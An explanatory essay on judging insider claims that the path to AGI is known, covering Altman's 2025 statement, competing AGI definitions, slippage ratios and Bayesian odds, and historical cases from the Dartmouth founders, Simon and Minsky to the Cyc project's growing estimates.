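# How much weight insider claims of a known path to AGI deserve

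## What "we know how to build it" claims, and how to score it

In *Reflections*, a January 2025 post on his personal blog, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.

Long before OpenAI, people building a technology often announced that the science was settled and that only engineering, money and time remained. Some of them were right. Governments, investors and people choosing a career have to decide how much weight to give such a claim, but few of them can check it because most of the evidence stays inside the organisation whose head made it.

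### Path claims and date claims

A sentence like Altman's can carry three meanings. The weakest is that a route to the goal exists, as birds showed for heavier-than-air flight long before anyone built an aeroplane. A stronger meaning, the path claim, is that the builders know the route and have nothing further to discover, so only work remains. A listener may also hear a date claim, which is that the builders will reach the goal by a stated time. A path claim can be true even if the date claim is false, since a contractor who has built forty identical houses can still finish the next one a year late.

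Altman's post gives no date for its claim about AGI, but it does give one for the claim in the next sentence. There, Altman wrote that he believed the first AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produce. VentureBeat (2025) correctly reported that the post gave no timeline for AGI. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) combined the two claims and reported that he expected AGI within twelve months. Anyone who scored Altman from that article would have wrongly counted a missed AGI date against him.

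Altman's claim to know the path is more qualified in context. He added "as we have traditionally understood it", and elsewhere in the post he wrote that there was "still so much we don't know". About two weeks later, rumours spread on X that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI. Altman replied that the company had not built it and told fans to cut their expectations "100x" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). A few days before that reply, Noam Brown, a leading researcher at OpenAI, had written that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain".

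Whether Brown contradicted Altman, his chief executive, depends on what kind of problems Brown meant. If known methods would probably solve them with enough effort, both men could be right. If nobody had a method for them, Altman's sentence was false on its stronger reading. Neither man spelled this out, and discovery is hard to distinguish from engineering even afterwards. Altman's post describes models that reason through a problem as "the next paradigm", and Brown called o1, an early OpenAI model of that type, "a new scaling paradigm". Someone who had declared in 2022 that the route to AGI was known could count those models as further progress along that route, while a critic could count them as exactly the kind of discovery that the speaker had ruled out.

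Path claims are also harder to prove wrong than date claims because they set no deadline. Until AGI is built, the builders can always reply that they are on the right path and it is just longer than they thought. The claim clearly fails only if someone else gets there by a different path, or if the builders hit an obstacle that takes an idea they didn't have when they made the claim.

### What counts as AGI

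Coverage of that one post gave two different OpenAI definitions of AGI. TIME gave it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and VentureBeat as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Checking the first means looking at jobs, while a set of exams might be enough to check the second. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions a third definition that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, an AI that generates $100 billion in profits. That test depends on sales, so a popular product could pass it without being smarter than a person, and a brilliant system would fail it if nobody paid for it. Altman's "traditionally" probably refers to the definition about economically valuable work, which comes from OpenAI's founding charter, but he did not say so.

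The choice of wording moves forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in current use. It also reports a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates are 69 years apart, although on a plain reading the two questions describe much the same world.

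Definitions also change the verdict on systems that already exist. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and held it against six approaches, using evidence from 2024 and 2025:

| What the approach looks at | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
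| Place on a ladder of capability levels | No |
| Profile on tests modelled on human psychology | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without labour data |
| None: the approach doubts the term itself | Refuses to answer |

Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another scorer might fill some of these cells differently. But the disagreement also appears outside the exercise. Hendrycks and colleagues break human cognition into ten domains and test AI systems on each. Their measure puts GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, at 27 percent of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57 percent. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the language models of that time already were AGI, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of tasks nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser, in *AI labs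 are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, compares their view with that of Joscha Bach, a researcher who thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first.

Defining AGI as "human-level" instead does not help much. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues, as do many critics of the phrase, that humans differ enormously in their education and the tools available to them, and that there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare a machine with them.

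The people who choose the definition often have a stake in the answer. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the companies' definitions "political instruments", and Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets the definition also sets when someone can announce that AGI has arrived. The term once had contractual force at OpenAI through an agreement with Microsoft. By September 2026 it no longer did, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, described AGI to reporters as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Brockman also said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. A goal that loose is nearly impossible to miss, so a speaker earns little credit for reaching it.

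The claim is also ambiguous about which milestone it refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when people use it widely; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong by decades about another. In August 2026, Altman gave an example from his own forecasts. He had expected GPT-4 to upend the software business almost immediately when it appeared in 2023, and it did not. He blamed the economy's inertia and said that everyone had been too optimistic about timing, according to Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview. That explanation is convenient for someone who sells the technology, but it may be correct. If so, his mistake was about customers and their habits, and builders have no special insight into those.

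### What insiders see

An insider is someone who builds the technology, or leads the organisation building it, and sees results that outsiders do not. In AI, insiders see unreleased models, budgets, and training results such as how much a model improves with more computing power. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its flagship of September 2026, to add safety tests after concluding that the model's hacking abilities might cross a "critical" threshold. During the delay, its staff knew a good deal about a model that the public could not try. The people who planned Astra's training run also knew its size long before OpenAI disclosed at the launch that it was the company's largest so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips.

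Outsiders try to infer this information from how insiders behave. In January 2025, when OpenAI was still testing a reasoning model called o3, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, noticed that OpenAI employees had become "almost euphorically" optimistic online. He suggested that they were watching o3's results improve, and speculated that the company might have crossed a threshold beyond which its models could take over AI research. Altman tried to damp down this talk. Branwen's method was reasonable, since good private results can make employees cheerful, but their mood is only a crude measure of how good the results are.

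Private information also settles less than one might expect. Sarma et al. note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree sharply about timelines. Insiders have a clear advantage in predicting what the next model will do, but probably a much smaller one in judging obstacles that nobody has met yet. No one, inside or out, has a track record of predicting AGI.

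### Keeping score

Scoring a builder's claim requires its exact words and date, what the speaker meant by success, any deadline, and what happened. Altman's sentence is on record. It describes success as "AGI as we have traditionally understood it", which leaves room for interpretation. It includes no deadline, and people still argue about the outcome.

Where there is a deadline, the slippage ratio measures how far off it was:

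slippage ratio = time the goal actually took ÷ time predicted

The predicted and actual times both run from the day of the prediction. If an engineer promises in January 2020 to finish by January 2022, and finishes in January 2025, the ratio is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. A ratio of 1 means on time, and anything below 1 means early. Counting from the start of a long project would make a bad forecast look more accurate than it was. Counted from the prediction, a team that says "one more year" in its ninth year and then takes three has a ratio of 3. If nobody has reached the goal yet, the ratio is a minimum and rises every day. The ratio can't be calculated for a path claim without a date.

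### From a statement to a probability

A score for past claims is useful if it changes what someone believes on hearing the next one. The rule for that is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75 percent is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

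The prior odds are the odds before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the statement if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose you are waiting for a friend and put the odds that she will arrive within ten minutes at 1 to 1. She texts "nearly there". In your experience, she sends that message 80 percent of the time when she does arrive within ten minutes and 40 percent of the time when she doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 40 = 2, so the odds become 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. If she always sent the message, the ratio would be 1 and you would have learned nothing, however sincere she was. If she rarely sends it when lost, the text is strong evidence that she has found the right road, but much weaker evidence of when she will arrive. A lab's statement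 likewise needs one likelihood ratio for whether it knows the path to AGI and another for the date.

One bit of evidence changes the odds by a factor of two. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so your friend's text provided one bit, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 provides three, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Bits also measure how much better one forecaster did than another. If one forecaster gave an event an 80 percent chance, another gave it 20 percent, and it happened, the first gains two bits on the second for having given it four times the probability.

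### Which claims to examine

AI alone offers too few finished cases. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, which means whether things someone calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. The cases here therefore include other technologies. They begin with the founders of AI in 1955 and with Cyc, a long attempt to give a computer common sense by typing in rules. Next are the atomic bomb, the human genome and laser fusion, whose builders started with much of the theory in hand. The last cases are driverless cars, the scaling of language models, and recent statements by OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. In each case, the builders committed themselves before they knew the result, and the goal was definite enough to check, at least partly.

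Any such list leans towards famous failures. Confident predictions that go wrong are funny, so people repeat them for decades. When a prediction comes true, the product becomes ordinary and hardly anyone remembers that somebody predicted it. So the share of failures among well-known cases is a poor estimate of how often builders are wrong.

The list includes successes because the likelihood ratio requires them. The ratio compares how often builders speak confidently when they are right with how often they do so when they are wrong, and failures are evidence only about the second. Even with successes included, the list cannot show how many builders, successful or not, kept quiet, because each project came to attention partly through someone's bold claim about it. It can still show what separated the confident claims that came true from those that did not, such as a tested theory or a goal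 narrow enough that everyone would recognise when it had been reached.

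## The founders of AI, 1955 to 1973

Artificial intelligence got its name from a research proposal dated 31 August 1955. The proposal's signatories were John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire; Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard who had built a learning machine out of artificial nerve cells; Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded information theory. They wanted to bring ten researchers to Dartmouth for two months the following summer.

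In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer.

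This date claim is hard to prove wrong, since a single advance on one problem would satisfy it and nobody defined "significant". The four men came closer to a path claim when they discussed the obstacles. Computers might be too slow and too small to imitate the brain's higher functions, they wrote, but "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They blamed people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. They also acknowledged that more than routine work remained, for instance by asking for more theory on artificial nerve cells.

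Even so, McCarthy said half a century later that the workshop had fallen short of his hopes because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) included the remark in a review of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a funder that was trying to estimate when advanced AI might arrive.

### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was far more specific. On 14 November 1957 he spoke at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, giving an address he had written with Allen Newell, his collaborator at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation. In the published text, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they announced that "we now have the elements of a theory" of heuristic problem solving. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often helps but isn't guaranteed to work.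 They believed this theory explained how people solve messy problems and that programmers could use it to make computers solve them too.

Simon warned his audience that successful programs were still very few. He then predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. In the same period, he said, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He also said, without giving a date, that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind in "a visible future".

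IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Simon had forecast ten years and it took almost forty, a slippage ratio of about 4. No computer has ever held the title, but Simon had allowed for rules that kept machines out. Deep Blue's win gives little support to the theory he announced, because it relied on special hardware that examined some 200 million positions a second, which is nothing like how a person plays.

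Computers were already proving theorems in 1957, but only old ones. The Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw, had found proofs for theorems that Whitehead and Russell published decades earlier in *Principia Mathematica*. Simon's prediction required a computer to both discover and prove an important new theorem. In the early 2000s, Colton checked the record against that wording in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* and concluded that no computer had done both for any theorem mathematicians considered important. The four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to keep touching regions distinct on any map, does not meet the requirement. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1977 proof relied on a computer to check around 1,500 configurations, but people had conjectured the theorem in the nineteenth century, and Appel and Haken worked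 out the argument that determined what the computer had to check.

Later AI systems found much harder arguments on their own. In 2024 AlphaProof, a system built by Google DeepMind, solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The people who set those problems already had solutions, so none was a new theorem. Colton found that Simon's ten-year prediction had not come true some 45 years after the address, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is more than 4.

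The music prediction cannot be scored because Simon did not say which critics would have to accept the music, how many of them, or what would count as acceptance. By a lenient standard, the prediction had nearly come true before he made it, since he mentioned in the same address that ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was composing music that "a competent judge" had found aesthetically interesting. People could argue indefinitely over whether a stricter standard had been met.

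Whether the psychology prediction came true depends on its last few words. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) give it as theories in the form of programs "or of qualitative statements", which almost any theory in words would satisfy. The full version, quoted in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, required qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs. Psychology clearly had not met that condition by 1967. Even Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller was sympathetic to the idea, ran no simulations of thinking as late as 1969. The center owned a computer, but debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours a week it was in use in 1965–66. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists began to treat the mind as a computer only after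 they got personal computers, from the late 1970s. The prediction missed its deadline, and nobody has counted whether "most" theories ever took the form Simon described, so we don't know when, or whether, it was later fulfilled.

### Broader claims, and a quotation Minsky denied

In 1960 Simon went further and wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people who quote this line exaggerate it, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground and serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people could keep those jobs even if machines were able to do them, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to leave the typing to him. Simon also introduced the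 sentence with the word "technologically", which suggests he was forecasting what machines would be able to do. The context therefore softens his forecast about employment much more than his forecast about machines, which had not come true by 1980.

Minsky was more careful at first. In 1961, when he was 33, he said only that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline passed in the 1990s.

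The most extravagant forecast of the period may not be genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach that quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. He had a motive to disown the quotation, but Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who worked on the Stanford robot that Darrach featured, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context and that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could roam the moon for months at a time, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

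Minsky later said that in 1970 he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find him saying so before 1981, so this does not establish what he thought in 1970 either. Minsky should be judged by the 1967 sentence, which he wrote himself.

### From small problems to large ones

The founders had real results behind their confidence. The Logic Theorist compared its current position with its goal and chose steps that reduced the difference, rather than trying every possible proof. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, applied the same idea outside logic by working backwards from a goal and breaking it into subgoals. Someone who wants to hang a picture, for example, needs a nail in the wall and therefore a hammer, so if the hammer is in the garage, the first step is to go there. According to "Allen Newell", a chapter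 of the memoir *This Could Be Important*, the two programs seemed to confirm an old belief that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence. If a machine could do the hardest thing people do, it ought to be able to do the rest.

Other programs gave similar evidence. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote one that learned checkers. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reports that it eventually played at the level of a good county player, far better than Samuel. Its success weakened the common objection that a computer can only give back what its programmer puts in.

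The mistaken inference was that methods that worked on small problems would keep working as the problems grew. Suppose a program searching for a proof can apply any of 10 rules at each step. A proof of 4 steps is one of 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible sequences, and each further step multiplies that number by 10. A heuristic that rules out all but 3 of the choices at each step greatly shrinks the search, but the number of sequences still triples with every step. The table shows how long a complete search takes a computer that checks a million sequences a second, far faster than any machine of 1957.

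| Steps in the proof | 10 choices per step | 3 choices per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 seconds | less than 0.0001 seconds |
| 10 | 2.8 hours | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 3.2 million years | 58 minutes |
| 40 | about 3 × 10²⁶ years | 385,000 years |

The heuristic cut the search from 3.2 million years to an hour, but the search again takes too long when it has to go twenty steps further. Someone who had seen the improvement could easily believe that the problem was solved. With 10 choices per step, even a computer a million times as fast can search only six steps further in the same time.

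Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion, and Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, described it as the "natural enemy" of everyone in the field. The founders knew about it. McCarthy and colleagues had noted in 1955 that trying all possible answers in order is inefficient. But the founders wrongly assumed that heuristics would continue to keep the explosion under control.

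In the cases Michie describes, knowledge of the particular problem made the search manageable. One of his examples asks whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. A program that tries arrangements one after another will have too many to get through. A person may notice that the two missing squares are the same colour and that every domino covers one black and one white square, so the dominoes can't cover the board, whatever its size, as long as each side has an even number of squares. Michie wrote that nobody had yet devised a program that could invent such a way of seeing a problem, but people could put the knowledge in by hand. DENDRAL, a program that identified chemicals from laboratory measurements, used stored chemical knowledge and two kinds of measurement to narrow 14,715,813 possible structures for one compound down to one.

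Newell seems to have recognised the difficulty early. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), after the first programs he worked increasingly on the limitations that kept them from growing into a general theory of the mind, and he was still doing so when he published his last book in 1990. Simon later gave hardware some of the credit for progress, telling Creative Computing (1983) that computing power had become cheap enough to make many AI schemes cost-effective only in the previous five or ten years. That is hard to reconcile with the Dartmouth proposers' view that machine capacity was not the main obstacle.

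### Why the Dartmouth proposal looked reasonable

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) tried to judge the Dartmouth proposal using only what people knew in 1955, and concluded that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available. The proposal's four signatories were as expert as anyone could be in a field that did not yet exist. Some had built working computers, so they knew firsthand what a machine could and could not do. They divided the problem into parts and pointed to earlier work on several of them.

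Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the founders' confidence came from an unstated argument. The founders had a record of making simple models of complicated problems and turning the models into something useful, and intelligence looked like another problem of that sort. Computers already did arithmetic that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody had reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder, though it turned out to be much harder. Michie repeats an example from the language researcher Terry Winograd, in which councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, in one version because "they" feared violence and in the other because "they" advocated revolution. Readers know at once who "they" are in each version, but they rely on a lifetime's acquaintance with politics, which rules of grammar don't supply.

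A careful critic could have raised doubts even in 1955. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about 9 kilobytes. Anyone who thought such a machine could match a brain had to assume that most of what the brain does is waste. Philosophers had also spent centuries finding complications in the mind, and the first successes of formal logic might have been the easy ones. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have been close to ideal if its authors had admitted they could not tell which parts would be hard.

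Their overall verdict, that such plausible predictions have rarely turned out so wrong, is a little harsh on a text that promised only "a significant advance", but it is fairer to the assumption behind it. They distinguish "grind", work that will reach the goal if people put in enough effort, from "insight", ideas that nobody has had yet. Managers can often predict grind quite well, but hardly anyone can predict insight. Claiming to know the path amounts to saying that only grind is left, and the founders' experience gave them no way to check that for problems larger than any they had tried.

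Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, did better than the Dartmouth group, though by the usual tests of expertise they should have been far more reliable. In a 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that AI research kept following a pattern of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty. He also pointed to the ambiguity of language and to the unconscious processes people use to recognise things. Muehlhauser and Armstrong et al. both judge him largely right about the AI of the 1960s. Dreyfus was rude about the field, which made it easier for its members to ignore him.

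### What other computer scientists expected

Many people closer to the field than Dreyfus also doubted the fast timetable. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a type of computer that did not yet exist. Two years later he expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but he put machines smarter than people "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At the 1961 discussion, McCarthy and Minsky both tried to persuade John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who admitted he was no expert on computers, that he was too pessimistic. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied that these were "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

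The earliest known poll on when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human dates from 1972, and Michie published it the next year. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of these forecasts had still not been proved wrong more than forty years later. The 20-to-50-year period ended in 2022, so those forecasts were wrong unless one counts that year's language models as human-level.

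The poll is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie wrote little about the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. More seriously, the poll came fifteen years after Simon's address, when some of the enthusiasm had already worn off, so it cannot show what the same people would have answered in 1957. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications contained no timetable, so the few famous predictions may reflect who chose to make them.

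The optimists also changed their minds. I. J. Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, guessed in 1962 that machines would surpass people around 1978. In 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. By 1977 McCarthy was telling a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, which is close to saying that no path was known. He said success would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it might come in five years or five hundred.

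Muehlhauser guesses that, without hindsight, he might have joined the enthusiasts if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. After 40 hours of serious study, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to doubters like Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't know this, since he has only read the early arguments knowing how things turned out.

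The British government got its advice from someone in roughly that position. The chairman of the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an independent view of AI. In *Lighthill Report* (1972), Lighthill described how the field looked to a layman after two months with the literature and blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. The council published his survey with replies from four scientists, including Michie, as *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities.

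American funders had begun to retreat earlier. In 1966 an advisory committee found no prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text, and the government cancelled its funding for that work. Some funding for AI continued, and Nils Nilsson, a historian of the field, calls 1975 to 1985 its "boomtimes". But after about 1973 few experts spoke of human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, and the new enthusiasm was for expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge of one narrow job.

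## Cyc: common sense as a matter of typing in enough rules

Expert systems did useful work in the 1980s, but they failed absurdly outside their speciality. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots, because its rules didn't include the fact that cars don't catch diseases. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who had left a professorship at Stanford, thought he could fix this. In 1984 he began a project called Cyc (from "encyclopedia") at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He planned to have his team type in, piece by piece, the common sense that people never bother to write down, until a computer had about as much of it as a person.

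In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped build the chemistry program DENDRAL at Stanford, explained why they expected general intelligence to follow. They proposed that "no sophisticated, as-yet-unknown control structure is required for intelligent behavior". They thought researchers already understood deduction, analogy and other kinds of reasoning well enough, and that the bottleneck was knowledge. McCarthy had said ten years earlier that AI needed its Einsteins before its Manhattan Project, but Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the Manhattan Project could start.

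Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim is the closest earlier one to Altman's "we know how to build AGI". Unlike Altman, they also estimated how much work remained.

### How Cyc reaches a conclusion

Cyc consists of a store of statements, called assertions, and programs that draw conclusions from them. Its staff write the assertions in a logical language named CycL. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through a small example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? To answer, the program needs six assertions:

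- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

The assertion that people love their children looks like this in logic:

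∀x ∀y ((Person(x) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, for any x and y, if x is a person and x is y's parent, then x loves y. The program combines this with the assertion about daughters and concludes that the person loves the girl. The person can see that she is walking for the first time, which is an accomplishment, so the person is happy and therefore smiling. The program reaches this conclusion by assuming that the person is not smiling and working until it hits a contradiction. Parents don't always love their children, so the result is a strong argument and not a proof. But anyone who asks why the program reached its conclusion can read every step.

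To find out what to enter, the team went through encyclopedia articles and newspaper stories looking for what the writers had left out. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives one of their test cases, two sentences saying that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened. A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. A computer can infer this only if somebody has told it that the dead don't have feelings about events and that news of famous people travels.

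The job was less hopeless than it sounds, because one general assertion can replace a huge number of specific ones. Stating separately that a moose is not a mouse, and doing the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take about 100 million assertions. Cyc's staff instead entered the biologists' classification and a single rule that two groups share no members unless one is part of the other.

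### The threshold argument

Lenat's confidence came partly from two of his own programs that had stalled. AM began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, and produced hundreds of surprises before it stopped making progress. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields before it stalled too. Lenat concluded that both had too little knowledge to keep learning. He and Feigenbaum compared them to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the trees to start a blaze.

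Lenat and Feigenbaum reasoned that if a program learns faster the more it knows, it should at some point learn faster from books than from people typing in knowledge. They therefore planned three stages. People would enter knowledge by hand until reading became faster. Cyc would then read until it had caught up with what humanity knows, and after that it would have to make discoveries through its own research. They thought the first two stages might take about a decade each and would end in "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge".

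They guessed that Cyc would need 20 to 50 percent of "consensus reality", the things everyone assumes everyone else knows. They reasoned partly that a system with 30 percent of the concepts would have a 30 percent chance of already knowing the one that makes a good analogy. This is true only if good analogies are spread evenly over everything people know, which they admitted they had assumed for lack of data.

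Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that consensus reality would take about a million frames. A frame is a record of one concept, with slots for facts such as its colour or its use. One estimate multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which gives 900,000. Minsky supposed that people store four long-term memories an hour until adulthood, which gives 800,000 over some 200,000 hours. A Japanese dictionary project had arrived at a similar figure by counting words. Estimates based on the number of connections in the brain were far larger, but Lenat and Feigenbaum set them aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories. The agreement among the smaller figures is not very reassuring, since each depends on a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

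Lenat and colleagues estimated the labour by counting about 30,000 articles in a one-volume encyclopedia, most of them a paragraph long, and allowing one paragraph per person per day. At 200 working days a year, that comes to 150 person-years. Two years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum raised the estimate to 200 person-years and put the cost at $50 million.

They were candid about how confident they were in each claim. They saw "overwhelming evidence" that a program needs a lot of specific knowledge to do a difficult job, but only a "moderate basis" for the three stages, and "suggestive" evidence that anyone could complete them before 2000. Someone who read only the headline claim would have missed that their confidence was lowest in the part that mattered most.

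### Ten times the work

Eleven years into the project, Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the team had put in a person-century of effort and entered roughly a million axioms about 100,000 general concepts. This was only about half the labour that the 1987 paper called for, so it was still fair to say that nobody had tried the plan.

Lenat's target for Cyc kept growing. In the 1990s, a WIRED interviewer pointed out to him in *CYC-O* that he had first thought a million rules would be enough, then two million, and now four million. "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are," Lenat replied, adding that Cyc would need 20 to 40 million more things over the next decade. In 2001 he hoped that internet volunteers would help Cyc reach 100 million assertions by 2007.

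The final figures come from Lenat and Marcus and from Liu, in *Cyc*, a critical history of the project that appeared in 2025.

| | 1985 estimate | 1987 estimate | By the early 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 150 person-years | 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | none given | $50 million | $200 million |
| Size | 30,000 encyclopedia articles | under 1 million frames | 30 million assertions |
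| Time for hand entry | about 10 years | about 10 years | nearly 40 years, and still going |

The costs are not adjusted for inflation, but $50 million in 1987 equals less than $150 million in 2023 dollars, so the project outspent its estimate either way. Size is harder to compare, because a frame holds several facts and an assertion holds one. The frame that Lenat and colleagues published for coke, the fuel, had fewer than ten entries. If that was typical, 30 million assertions equal at least three million frames, well above the estimate.

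Cyc never learned to read well enough to replace people typing in rules. Lenat is the best witness to this, since he had every reason to report such a success. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that staff still checked each axiom by hand before it went in, and that Cyc's grasp of ordinary language was often not good enough. They suggested having a large language model, a program trained to predict text, translate English into CycL. When the team tried this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, its translation of a sentence about someone touching a blue object on a certain date looked nearly right, but it had the date doing the touching. They still thought that correcting such output might be easier than getting Cyc to read English unaided, which the 1987 plan had counted on.

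Under that plan, reading should have become the faster method in about 1997. It still had not by 2025, so the slippage ratio was at least 3.8 (38 years elapsed ÷ 10 years planned).

### A bend in the curve that nobody had seen

Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan combined an estimate of how much work people would do with a conjecture about what would happen once they had done it. Doing the work, even ten times as much as estimated, is not evidence that the conjecture is true. A project can look healthy because it reports more assertions and person-years every year, while its researchers learn nothing about the conjecture.

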